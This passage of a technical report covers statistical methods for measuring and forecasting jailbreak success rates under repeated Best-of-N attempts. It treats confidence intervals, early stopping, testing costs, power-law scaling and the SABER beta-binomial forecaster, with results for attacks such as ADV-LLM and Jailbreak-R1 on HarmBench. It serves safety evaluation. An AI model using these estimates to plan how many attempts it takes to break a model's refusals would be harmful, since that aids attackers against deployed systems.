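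Even after 1,000 failed attempts at a single request, the success rate per attempt, θ, could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that 1,000 attempts at a request have less than a 10% chance of producing a success, the evaluator would need about 28,400 failures in a row (own arithmetic). A direct test measures the average over many requests much more precisely than it measures any one of them.

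### Uncertainty from few requests

The average has its own interval, which depends on K:

ASR@N ± 1.96 × s/√K

Here s is the standard deviation of the K estimates from step 4. If M = N, each estimate is 0 or 1, and s is √(ASR@N × (1 − ASR@N)). With 159 requests, a measured ASR@N of 50% has an interval of ±7.8 points. If none of the 159 requests breaks, the zero-success formula, with K in place of M, gives an upper limit of 1.9% for ASR@N. The upper limit of a two-sided interval is somewhat higher. Zhang and colleagues give 3.6% for an attack that broke none of 100 requests, where the one-sided formula gives 3.0%.

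This interval treats the benchmark as a random sample of the harmful requests that matter. It already includes the noise from few attempts, so the evaluator should not add that a second time. If only the listed requests matter, the noise from attempts is all that remains. With M = N, the interval becomes

ASR@N ± 1.96 × √((ASR@2N − ASR@N)/K)

The formula follows from the variance of a single request's result, (1 − θ)^N − (1 − θ)^(2N). This is the request's chance of surviving N attempts minus its chance of surviving 2N, so results are noisy when doubling the attempts would break many more requests.

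An example shows the relative size of the two sources of uncertainty (own arithmetic). Suppose θ varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a two-parameter family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the values Feng and colleagues used in a simulation. ASR@1 is then 9.1% and ASR@1,000 is 89.4%. With 159 requests and 1,000 attempts on each, the interval for ASR@1,000 is ±2.5 points for the listed requests and ±4.8 points for harmful requests in general. Unlimited attempts on the same 159 requests would narrow the second interval only to ±4.1 points, so an evaluator who wants a result that holds beyond the benchmark needs more requests.

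Attempt noise can still be large when a defense leaves θ low. Zhang and colleagues saw one result fall from 15 to 8 broken requests out of 100 when they repeated the run with a different random seed.

Many papers compute intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data many times and recording how the result varies. When M = N, resampling attempts tends to produce rates that are too low, because a request with one success in 100 attempts loses that success in 37% of resamples. This probably explains why Zhang and colleagues report a lopsided interval of 51% to 70% around a measured 67%. They describe the lower end as conservative.

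### Early stopping

An evaluator who only wants to know whether each request breaks can stop work on it at its first success, and so may not need all 159,000 attempts of a full test with 159 requests and N = 1,000. The evaluator makes attempt j + 1 only if the first j attempts failed, which happens on a share 1 − ASR@j of the requests. The expected number of attempts per request is therefore the sum

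(1 − ASR@0) + (1 − ASR@1) + … + (1 − ASR@(N − 1))

where ASR@0 is zero. For a Beta distribution, Feng and colleagues give the exact value of each term:

1 − ASR@j = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + j) / (Γ(β) Γ(α + β + j))

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. If α is not 1, the sum simplifies (own derivation) to

((N + α + β − 1)(1 − ASR@N) − (α + β − 1)) / (1 − α)

In the example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, early stopping needs about 172 attempts per request, or 27,400 in all, which is 83% fewer than the full test.

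Early stopping saves few attempts when the model is robust, because a request that never succeeds uses all N. The average number of attempts per request is therefore at least N × (1 − ASR@N). If α is 0.02 instead of 0.4, ASR@1,000 falls to 10.7% and the expected number of attempts per request rises to 911, or about 144,900 in total, which is only 9% fewer than without early stopping (own arithmetic).

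The 2024 Best-of-N study stopped trying each request after the first success and published success rates at seven values of N up to 10,000. By my own arithmetic, these rates imply an average of between 1,430 and 2,370 attempts per request on GPT-4o, where the final success rate was 89%, and between 5,410 and 6,650 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, where it was 50%.

Hughes and colleagues put the cost of those runs at $866 for GPT-4o and $3,428 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their costs for smaller N may be too low. For GPT-4o, they give $8.66 for 100 attempts and $86.60 for 1,000, exactly in proportion to N. With early stopping, cost should rise more slowly than N because fewer requests remain as the run continues, so the smaller figures look like scaled-down averages. If the full run did cost $866, the first 100 attempts per request probably cost $20 to $47 (own arithmetic).

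### What early stopping gives up

Early stopping still gives the whole curve up to N, since ASR@j is the share of requests whose first success came by attempt j. But the evaluator doesn't learn how many of the N attempts would have succeeded, so they cannot use the combinatorial estimator to reduce noise.

It also leaves little information about θ. If the first success comes on attempt T, the natural estimate of θ is 1/T, which Hughes and colleagues used in part of their forecasting. This estimate is too high on average because a lucky early success makes it much too large. For θ = 0.01, it averages 4.7 times the true value (own arithmetic).

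A false alarm from the judge also ends the run on that request. In the 2024 study, success rates on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seemed to level off at large N because human reviewers later rejected some of the answers that had ended runs. An evaluator who has the full set of responses can apply a second judge afterwards, as Zhang and colleagues did with 310,000 responses. If the run stopped early, a stricter judge may reject the only recorded success, and the evaluator can't know what the next attempt would have produced.

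### What the calls cost

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at the same prices as Astra. A cheap judge such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna cost only $0.10 and $0.50 in September.

The table shows this report's own calculations, which apply these prices to K = 159 and N = 1,000. They assume a 200-token prompt, a 500-token answer (the limit that Feng and colleagues set for GPT-4.1-mini), and a judge that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 10 at Luna's prices. The last row adds 2,000 reasoning tokens, billed as output, which brings the price to about 10 cents per attempt.

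| Target price per million tokens (input/output) and output length | Full test | Early stopping, ASR@1,000 = 89.4% | Early stopping, ASR@1,000 = 10.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2/$10, 500 tokens | $875 | $150 | $800 |
| $8/$40, 500 tokens | $3,450 | $595 | $3,140 |
| $8/$40, 2,500 tokens | $16,200 | $2,790 | $14,700 |

Output length affects cost as much as the choice of model. Refusals are usually short, so a robust model that does not reason at length may cost less to test than the table suggests.

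The judge accounts for only $17 of each full test. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues found that a GPT-4o judge made up 95% of the cost when the target was a cheap model. With a strong judge priced at $8 and $40 per million tokens, 159,000 verdicts would cost about $1,340. Caching the fixed part of the judge's instructions lowers this, since Anthropic charges $0.20 instead of $8 per million tokens to reread cached text on Claude Fable 5.2.

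Evaluators pay less if they can wait for results. Anthropic takes 50% off input and output tokens for batches that it processes asynchronously, and OpenAI also lists half-price rates. The discount suits a full test but is less suited to early stopping, because the evaluator learns of a success only when the batch returns. Evaluators can compromise by sending 100 attempts per request at a time and dropping the broken requests after each round. In the example with α = 0.4, this takes 241 attempts per request instead of 172, but at half price they cost as much as 121 at full price (own arithmetic).

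### When to test directly

At these prices, a company deciding whether to release a model can afford a direct test of one strong attack at N = 1,000. It should prefer this to a prediction, since an error could cost far more than the few thousand dollars the prediction saves. At N = 100, the full test costs a tenth as much, so there is little reason to extrapolate.

Cost becomes an obstacle as N or the number of comparisons grows. A full test at N = 10,000 costs about $34,500 in the middle row of the table and $162,000 in the last. Testing ten attacks on five versions of a model at N = 1,000 takes 50 full tests, or about $173,000 at the middle row's price. Testers can then use predictions to shorten the list of comparisons and run direct tests on those that affect the decision.

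A full count is worth the extra attempts when the evaluator also wants to estimate θ, change the judge later or check a prediction method. Early stopping is enough when the only question is how many requests break by attempt N and the judge rarely gives false positives. Early stopping helps least with robust models, which are also the hardest to predict from a small sample because they produce few successes.

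## Predicting large budgets from about a hundred attempts per request

Predicting ASR@N from about n = 100 attempts per request is hard mainly because of the requests on which every attempt failed. The evaluator has to infer how vulnerable these requests are from the success counts on the whole benchmark.

### Two shortcuts that fail

The simplest way to predict success is to use the average success rate for θ in 1 − (1 − θ)^N, as if every request were equally vulnerable. This overestimates success. In the example from the last section, θ follows a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, and its average is 9.1%. The formula predicts that 100 attempts will break more than 99.9% of requests, but the true figure is 73.6%. The estimate is too high because much of the average comes from requests that break easily, and extra successes on those don't help the attacker break the others.

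Another shortcut keeps the requests separate but takes each observed rate at face value. It computes k/n for every request, where k is the number of successes, and averages the results:

(1/K) × Σ [1 − (1 − k/n)^N]

Feng and colleagues call this the naive estimate and use it as their baseline. It predicts too few successes. For example, a request with θ = 0.002 has an 82% chance of no successes in 100 attempts. The naive estimate is then zero at any N, although the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 86%.

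By contrast, a request with one success in 100 attempts has an observed rate of 1%, so the formula gives it a 99.996% chance of breaking within 1,000 attempts. When N is much larger than n, the naive estimate is therefore almost exactly the share of requests that have already broken, and using it to predict ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts gives almost the same number as ASR@100.

The table compares both shortcuts with the true values for the Beta(0.4, 4) example (own arithmetic).

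| N | True ASR@N | Average θ for every request | Naive estimate from n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% | 39.9% |
| 100 | 73.6% | over 99.9% | 68.6% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 100% | 73.6% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | 100% | 73.6% |

### Why the average falls as a power law

Predicting more accurately requires modeling how the unbroken share shrinks as N grows. On a single request, the failure chance (1 − θ)^N falls exponentially, because every further attempt multiplies it by the same factor. The average over a benchmark falls much more slowly. In the 2024 Best-of-N data, it roughly follows a power law, N^(−b), so every tenfold increase in N divides the failure rate by the same factor. Schaeffer and colleagues explained how the average can follow a power law even though the failure chance on each request falls exponentially.

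An invented example shows the mechanism (own arithmetic). Suppose half of the requests have θ = 0.1, a quarter have θ = 0.01, an eighth have θ = 0.001, and so on. Within each group, the unbroken share falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Across all requests, however, 33% remain unbroken after 100 attempts, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in N breaks nearly all of one more group and halves the overall unbroken share, which is a power law with b = 0.30.

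The same holds for smooth distributions. N attempts break nearly all requests with θ well above 1/N and very few with θ well below it, so the unbroken share follows the share of requests with θ below about 1/N. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, 12.0% of requests have θ below 0.001, and 10.6% remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts (own arithmetic).

Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version. They measure failure as −log(ASR@N), which is close to 1 − ASR@N once most requests have broken. If the density of θ near zero behaves like C × θ^(b − 1), then for large N

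−log(ASR@N) ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(−b)

Conversely, under mild conditions, a power law in N implies a density of this form near zero. A uniform distribution gives b = 1 if it starts at zero, but no power law if it starts above zero, because attacks then soon succeed on even the hardest requests.

For the text attack in the 2024 study, the fitted exponents b range from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o mini. At these values, making ten times as many attempts reduces −log(ASR) by about 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 68% on GPT-4o mini (our calculation).

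The attack success rate on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law would allow. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the absence of very hard requests, since the attack succeeded on every request within the 10,000 attempts allowed. A power-law forecast for such a model would underestimate the attacker's success rate.

The evidence is stronger for mathematics than for jailbreaks. The mathematics data include 10,000 independent attempts at each of 128 problems, and attempts continued even after one succeeded. The jailbreak runs came in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success, so they contain much less information about each request.

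A power law can also arise in another way. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted the success curves of language models on mathematics and coding tasks with two different models. One lets difficulty vary between problems. The other gives every problem the same difficulty but assumes that attempts become less independent as they accumulate, so that k attempts are worth only

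1 + 2^(−κ) + 3^(−κ) + … + k^(−κ)

independent ones, where κ sets how fast their value declines. Both models matched the curves well, so the shape of the average curve cannot show which mechanism is at work. Results for individual problems can, and the exponential falls that Schaeffer and colleagues found on the mathematics problems favor differences in difficulty.

### From a Beta distribution to ASR@N

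Feng and colleagues turned this explanation into a forecasting method called SABER, short for "scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk". SABER assumes that attempts on a request are independent and that θ follows a Beta distribution across requests, with density

θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1) / B(α, β)

B(α, β) is the beta function, the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. A smaller α means more requests have θ close to zero, and a larger β makes high values of θ rarer. The average θ is α/(α + β).

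The share of requests that survive N attempts is the average of (1 − θ)^N over this distribution:

1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − θ)^N × θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1) / B(α, β) dθ

with θ running from 0 to 1. The two powers of 1 − θ combine into (1 − θ)^(β + N − 1). What remains under the integral has the form of a Beta density with β + N in place of β, and by definition it integrates to B(α, β + N). Therefore

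1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

This is the gamma-function formula from the discussion of early stopping, written more compactly.

Following the requests one attempt at a time gives the same result (own derivation). Among requests that have survived j attempts, θ follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β + j, so the next attempt breaks a share α/(α + β + j) of them. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, the first attempt breaks 9.1% of requests, the 101st breaks 0.38% of the survivors, and the 1,001st breaks 0.04%. The share falls because the easier requests have already broken, while the attack's strength stays the same.

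For large N, the ratio of gamma functions simplifies and leaves a power law:

1 − ASR@N ≈ Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N^(−α)

The exponent depends only on α, and β affects only the constant in front. In the example, the constant is 1.689 and 1,000^(−0.4) is 0.0631. Their product is 0.107, so the estimated ASR@1,000 is 89.3%, compared with the exact value of 89.4%.

The approximation fails for small N. At N = 10 it gives 32.7% instead of 40.7%, and at N = 1 it gives a negative success rate (own arithmetic). Feng and colleagues correct it by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which gives 40.7% at N = 10. Software can also compute the exact formula from logarithms of gamma functions, so an evaluator who has α and β does not need the approximation.

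Neither formula was new in 2026. Schaeffer and colleagues had published both a year earlier, and Levi had derived them in October 2024 for mathematics and coding. Levi's version describes the chance of failure instead of success, which swaps the roles of α and β. It also multiplies the curve by a ceiling below 100%, whereas SABER's standard formula assumes that every request eventually succeeds. Levi's fits gave an α of about 0.35 in the notation used here, within the range of the jailbreak exponents above. SABER added a careful way to estimate α from few attempts and tested the resulting predictions on jailbreaks.

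### Estimating α and β from the counts

The evaluator observes only the number of successes k in n attempts, not θ itself. Fitting a Beta distribution directly to the observed rates k/n treats noisy measurements as exact. It also fails for requests with no successes, because the fit uses the logarithm of the observed rate, which is undefined at zero.

SABER works with the counts instead. If θ follows a Beta distribution, the probability of k successes in n attempts is

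C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

which statisticians call the beta-binomial distribution. The method chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. In practice, a standard numerical optimizer maximizes the log-likelihood

Σ log B(k + α, n − k + β) − K × log B(α, β)

where the sum runs over the K requests. The factor C(n, k) drops out because it does not depend on α or β.

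For a request with no successes, the likelihood is the chance that all n attempts fail. The fit therefore treats the request as evidence that some values of θ are low, without setting its θ to zero. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, about 42 of 159 requests would remain unbroken after 100 attempts. The model predicts that the next 900 attempts would break 25 of those 42 (own arithmetic), while the naive estimate predicts none.

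If the number of attempts differs between requests, the formula uses each request's own n. The fit therefore also works when the evaluator stops a request early, at its first success. If that success came on attempt T, the evaluator enters k = 1 and n = T. The likelihood is still correct because the stopping rule changes only the constant factor (own derivation). The estimates are less precise than with complete counts, since each request supplies at most one success.

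Feng and colleagues have released SABER as an open-source Python package. It takes the success counts and the numbers of attempts, and returns the predicted ASR@N, a confidence interval and the number of attempts needed to reach a target rate.

### Plug-in and anchored predictions

With estimates of α and β in hand, there are two ways to predict ASR@N. The plug-in estimator puts both into the power law:

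ASR@N ≈ 1 − Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N^(−α)

The anchored estimator starts from the success rate that the evaluator has already measured at n attempts. The power law applies at n as well as at N, and dividing one expression by the other removes the constant:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

The starting point thus comes from the sample, and the fitted distribution determines only how fast the unbroken share shrinks. An error in β then matters little, and the starting point stays right even if θ does not quite follow a Beta distribution. Feng and colleagues found that the anchored version did best in most cases and used it for their main results.

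For the Beta(0.4, 4) example, ASR@100 is 73.6%, so 26.4% of requests remain unbroken. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies this share by 10^(−0.4), or 0.398, leaving 10.5% unbroken and a predicted ASR@1,000 of 89.5%. The prediction is slightly above the true 89.4% because the power law is still only approximate at n = 100 (own arithmetic).

### How wide the interval should be

The confidence interval that Feng and colleagues propose for the anchored estimator reflects only the uncertainty in α. The standard error (SE) of α follows from how sharply the likelihood peaks at its maximum. The ends of the 95% interval for ASR@N are then

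1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^(α ± 1.96 × SE)

With 159 requests, 100 attempts per request, and the example's α = 0.4, their formula gives a standard error of about 0.05. The interval for ASR@1,000 is about 87% to 91.5%, or roughly ±2.3 points (own arithmetic).

This is too narrow, because the formula treats the measured ASR@n as exact. If the benchmark's 159 requests are treated as a sample of harmful requests in general, a measured ASR@100 of 73.6% has an interval of ±6.9 points. The factor of 0.398 shrinks this to ±2.7 points at N = 1,000, which is larger than the uncertainty from α. The two errors tend to reinforce each other, because a sample with too many unbroken requests lowers both ASR@n and the estimate of α.

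Allowing for both errors and their correlation gives an interval of about ±4.8 points, twice as wide as the published ±2.3. The published interval would contain the true value only about two times in three, instead of 95% of the time (own arithmetic). An evaluator can get a more realistic interval by resampling whole requests, with their counts, and repeating the fit and prediction on each resample.

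A direct test with 1,000 attempts on each of the same requests also has an uncertainty of ±4.8 points. If θ follows a Beta distribution, the other 900 attempts per request therefore add almost no precision, but they mean the result no longer depends on assuming that distribution.

### How many attempts reach a target rate

An evaluator may instead want to know how many attempts an attacker needs to break a given share of requests, τ. Solving the anchored formula for N gives

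N = n × ((1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ))^(1/α)

In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, this predicts that breaking 95% of requests takes about 6,400 attempts per request, while the exact Beta formula gives 6,630. Reaching 99% takes about 371,000, because each further reduction in the unbroken share requires a much larger increase in attempts (own arithmetic).

The predicted number of attempts needed to reach 95% is very sensitive to α. It would rise to 11,600 if the estimate of α were 0.35 instead of 0.4, about one standard error too low, and fall to 4,000 if the estimate were 0.45. The same two errors would move the predicted ASR@1,000 only to 88.2% and 90.6% (own arithmetic). An assessment should therefore lead with the success rate at a stated budget and give the number of attempts for a target rate only as a range.

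The paper's explanation of this formula gets the effect of α backwards. Feng and colleagues write that a small α means rapidly growing risk and a modest number of attempts, and that a large α means slower growth. Under their formula, risk grows faster when α is large. Starting from an ASR@100 of 73.6%, an attacker needs about 800 attempts to reach 95% if α is 0.8, but about 409,000 if α is 0.2 (own arithmetic).

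With n = 200 and a goal of 95%, the inverse formula predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts for three combinations of attack, target and judge. The measured values were 484, 320 and 223. These are good results, but the largest measured value is only 2.4 times n, and in the third case the attack needed barely more attempts than the evaluator had already made. The test therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of several thousand attempts.

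### The main experiment

The main test of SABER used the 159 HarmBench requests and all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. The attacks were random text variation, ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model trained to rewrite harmful requests using a range of strategies. The targets were GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. One judge was HarmBench's classifier, and the other was GPT-4.1-mini following written rules.

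For each combination, Feng and colleagues randomly drew 100 of the 10,000 stored attempts per request and predicted ASR@1,000 from them. They repeated this five times and compared the average prediction with the value from the full set.

| Attack | Target | Judge | Naive estimate | SABER | Measured ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
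| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 58.9% | 70.0% | 72.2% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Text variation | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| Text variation | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 67.0% | 82.5% | 88.6% |
| Text variation | Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 81.1% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
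| Text variation | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 65.4% | 88.9% | 88.0% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench | 97.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 90.3% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 86.5% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 73.3% | 90.6% | 92.7% |

SABER was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the naive estimate by 12.04. SABER's largest error was 6.05 points, or about 10 of the 159 requests. It occurred for text variation against GPT-4.1-mini, with the same model as judge.

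Increasing the attempts per request from n = 50 to n = 200 reduced the average error for N = 1,000 from 2.3 points to 1.3. Very small samples also worked for smaller target budgets. With 10 attempts per request, SABER predicted an ASR@50 of 93.1% for Jailbreak-R1 against GPT-4.1-mini under HarmBench's judge. The measured value was 93.3%, and the naive estimate was 70.6%.

The paper's introduction gives SABER's average error as 1.25 points, and a later passage gives 1.8 points for SABER and 9.4 for the naive estimate at the same n and N. The abstract's figures, 1.66 and 12.04, are better to quote because they match the averages of the 12 published results. They measure the error of an average of five predictions. An evaluator has only one sample, so SABER's expected error is slightly larger, about 1.7 points (own arithmetic from the published spread).

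### How much the experiment proves

The experiment clearly shows that SABER beats the naive estimate, but the naive estimate is a weak baseline because it is little more than ASR@100. Ten of the 12 measured values exceed 87%, so even guessing 95% every time would have given an average error of only 7.1 points (own arithmetic). That guess is chosen with hindsight, but it easily beats the naive estimate. SABER's error is less than a quarter of the guess's.

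In three combinations, the attack had already broken more than 97% of requests within 100 attempts, which left almost nothing to predict. Two of the three used ADV-LLM against Llama-3.1-8B, and ADV-LLM's developers had trained it on HarmBench with Llama-3-8B, a closely related model. Without these three combinations, SABER's average error rises to 2.1 points (own arithmetic).

The errors also tend to understate the risk. SABER predicted too low a success rate in nine of the 12 combinations and too high a rate in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency but do not identify its cause.

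The results for text variation against GPT-4.1-mini suggest a reason. Under HarmBench's judge, the share of requests still unbroken fell from about 23% at 100 attempts to 7.4% at 1,000, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.49. The predictions imply an estimated α of only about 0.33 (own arithmetic). The exponent depends on the requests with θ near zero, but the Beta distribution is fitted to all the counts, including those of requests that break easily. If no Beta distribution fits both kinds of request well, the estimate of α is a compromise between them.

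Some independent evidence suggests that the Beta shape is not always right. Schaeffer and colleagues needed an extra parameter to fit their data well, because the highest θ on a benchmark was often only 0.01 or 0.1, while a standard Beta distribution extends to 1. In the SABER experiment, three of the 12 combinations failed a statistical test of the Beta assumption, including the one with the largest prediction error.

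The tests also covered a narrow range of conditions. Llama-3.1-8B dates from July 2024 and GPT-4.1-mini from April 2025, and neither had extra defenses. The experiment checked predictions only up to N = 1,000, which excludes the N = 5,000 of the organized group described earlier. The 12 main results used the same 159 requests for prediction and measurement, so the error of 1.66 points reflects only the extrapolation from few attempts to many. When Feng and colleagues fitted SABER on a subset of the requests, the average error rose to 2.1 points with 80 requests and 2.9 points with 40. Those subsets still came from HarmBench, so predictions for harmful requests outside that benchmark remain untested.

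High success rates also weaken the case for prediction. Given the fitted α and β, a direct test up to N = 1,000 with early stopping would have needed fewer than 100 attempts per request on average in six of the 12 combinations, so prediction would have taken more attempts than measuring directly. In the other six, the direct test would have needed between about 150 and 330 attempts (own arithmetic).

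Prediction would save far more attempts on a robust model. If ASR@1,000 is 10%, a forecast from 100 attempts per request would use almost 90% fewer attempts than a direct test with early stopping (own arithmetic). The lowest ASR@1,000 measured in the experiment was 72%, so SABER's accuracy on such robust models is unknown.

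## Dividing a fixed test budget

An evaluator with a budget of 15,900 attempts could make 100 on each of HarmBench's 159 requests, make extra attempts on the hard requests and fewer on the rest, make ten on each of 1,590 requests, or test a smaller set directly. The best choice depends on how robust the model is and on whether the evaluator wants results for the listed requests or for harmful requests in general.

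### The beta-binomial fit before SABER

Kazdan and colleagues published the central idea of SABER in October 2025. Like SABER, they fit a beta-binomial model and extrapolate from it, although the SABER paper does not cite them. They also critique older fitting methods and give a rule for choosing which request gets the next attempt.

The most common older method is to plot the success rate against the number of attempts on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line to the measured points and extend it. A line fitted to log(ASR@N) has no upper limit, and in tests by Kazdan and colleagues such lines often predicted success rates above 100%, which the researchers had to cap at 100% before calculating errors. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, the line through the exact values at 10 and 100 attempts reaches 133% at 1,000. The power law for −log(ASR@N) can't exceed 100%, and extending it from the same two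 points gives 90.1%, close to the true 89.4% (own arithmetic).

So a straight line can work well on suitable axes when the data contain no noise, but the noise in real samples violates two assumptions of linear regression. One is that each point has its own independent error. Kazdan and colleagues proved that if a request has both successes and failures, its estimated success rate at one N determines its estimates at every other N, because they all come from the same success count. A curve with 100 points therefore holds no more information than the counts, and one unlucky count shifts all the points in the same direction.

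Ordinary regression also assumes equal noise at every point. With n attempts on one request, the variance of the estimate is θ(1 − θ)/n at N = 1 and (1 − θ)^n − (1 − θ)^(2n) at N = n. For θ = 0.002 and n = 100, the standard deviations are 0.45 and 38.5 percentage points. The noise remains unequal after averaging over requests and taking logarithms. With 159 requests from the Beta(0.4, 4) example, the point at N = 100 is still about nine times as noisy as the point at N = 1 on the axes for −log(ASR@N) (own arithmetic). An ordinary regression weights both points equally, although the noisier one is closer to the budget the evaluator wants to predict.

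Robust models add a fourth difficulty: a sample without any successes has no logarithm to plot.

### Why the binned fit predicts too little

An earlier method, from the 2025 paper that explained the power law, fits a distribution of θ instead of a straight line. It estimates each request's success rate, sorts the estimates into bins, and fits a Beta distribution with an adjustable maximum to them. Kazdan and colleagues found that this method beats regression but consistently underestimates success at large budgets.

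The Beta(0.4, 4) example suggests why. After 100 attempts, 26.4% of requests have no successes, so their observed rate falls in the lowest bin. If that bin covers rates below 0.5%, only 22.8% of requests have a true rate that low (own arithmetic). The others had no successes by chance, but the fit treats them as nearly unbreakable.

The earlier researchers had used bins because they could not find a usable likelihood for a Beta distribution with an adjustable maximum. Kazdan and colleagues derived one. If θ cannot exceed m, the probability of k successes in n attempts is

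C(n, k)/B(α, β) × Σ (−1)^i × C(n − k, i) × m^(k + i) × B(k + i + α, β)

where i runs from 0 to n − k. The terms alternate in sign and can be very large, so the software divides them all by the largest one before adding them up. This prevents overflow, but it can't restore digits that cancel. The terms can add up to as much as (1 + m)^n in absolute value before they cancel. For n = 100, that is about 14,000 if m = 0.1 but about 10^30 if m = 1, and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits (own arithmetic). An evaluator with an m much above 0.3 should calculate the integral numerically instead.

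### What the tests on stored attempts found

Kazdan and colleagues compared the methods using stored records of 10,000 attempts on each of 100 to 200 problems. The problems came from Code Contests (programming), MATH (competition mathematics) and AdvBench (harmful requests), with three to six models for each. They shuffled the records, gave each method between 10 and 10,000 attempts in total, and predicted success at 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem. For a set of 128 problems, a total of 10,000 attempts allows about 78 per problem, while a total of 10 is too few to try every problem once.

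Their full method, which combines the beta-binomial fit with adaptive sampling, came closest to the true values across models and datasets. For some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods', so its typical error was about a third as large. The paper reports the AdvBench errors only as curves, with no percentage-point figure to compare with SABER's 1.66.

The paper credits its harmful-request data to the 2024 Best-of-N study, but that study reported its main results on HarmBench and stopped testing each request after its first success. It is unclear how such runs could supply 10,000 independent attempts per AdvBench request, so the results on mathematics and programming are firmer evidence for the method.

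### Which requests deserve more attempts

If the evaluator knew θ for every request, they could calculate the best way to distribute the attempts. With b attempts on a request, the observed rate has variance θ(1 − θ)/b. A small error in that rate changes the estimated failure chance, (1 − θ)^N, by N(1 − θ)^(N − 1) times as much. Squaring this factor and multiplying it by the variance gives the noise that the request contributes:

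N² × θ(1 − θ)^(2N − 1)/b

Kazdan and colleagues minimized the sum of these terms for a fixed total number of attempts. The best allocation makes b proportional to

√(θ(1 − θ)^(2N − 1))

To find where this peaks, take the logarithm of the expression under the root and set its derivative to zero:

1/θ − (2N − 1)/(1 − θ) = 0

The solution is θ = 1/(2N) (own derivation). For N = 1,000, the most informative requests have θ = 0.0005, and 100 attempts on such a request produce a success only 5% of the time. The table compares other values of θ (own arithmetic).

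| θ | Attempts deserved, relative to the peak | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 23% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 67% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.0005 | 100% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.002 | 45% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 0.03% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Requests with θ of 0.01 or more need almost no further attempts, because an attacker with 1,000 attempts will almost certainly break them. An even split still uses most attempts on requests that have already been broken.

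The formula is a guide to which requests matter, but the evaluator should not use it to set exact numbers. It requires the values of θ that the test is meant to estimate, and it relies on an approximation that holds only when each request has produced many successes. For θ = 0.0005, N = 1,000 and b = 100, the approximation gives a variance of 1.84, although a quantity between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25 (own arithmetic). The formula also minimizes the noise of separate estimates for each request, while the beta-binomial fit pools data across requests.

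### Giving the next attempt to the hardest request

In practice, Kazdan and colleagues give the next attempt to the request with the fewest successes so far. If the evaluator divides attempts evenly among tied requests, this amounts to early stopping while any request still has no successes, because a request with one success gets no more attempts until all the others have one too.

In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, allocating 15,900 attempts by this rule gives each unbroken request about 417 attempts, compared with 100 under an even allocation. About 24 of the 159 requests remain unbroken instead of 42, and a forecast for N = 1,000 extrapolates by a factor of 2.4 instead of 10. Even if the evaluator knew α and β exactly, chance would make a direct test differ from the forecast by up to about ±3.9 points after an even allocation and ±2.7 points after the adaptive one. The standard error of α hardly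 changes, at 0.053 compared with about 0.05 (own arithmetic).

As with early stopping, the adaptive counts are safe to use in the fit, but the average of the observed rates k/n is too high.

The rule's benefit depends on how many requests are easy. In one artificial test, Kazdan and colleagues made half of 100 problems easy (θ = 0.3) and half impossible. When attempts were divided evenly, the fit could not separate impossible problems from hard ones and overestimated success at N = 1,000. With the adaptive rule, the estimate reached the true value much faster. The rule also worked well when difficulties were evenly spread and when one very hard problem (θ = 0.0001) was placed among easy ones. It had little or no advantage when most problems were hard, because there were few easy problems to take attempts from.

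That last case resembles a well-defended model. With α = 0.02 and β = 4, ASR@1,000 is 10.7%, and the adaptive rule raises attempts on each unbroken request only from 100 to about 105 (own arithmetic).

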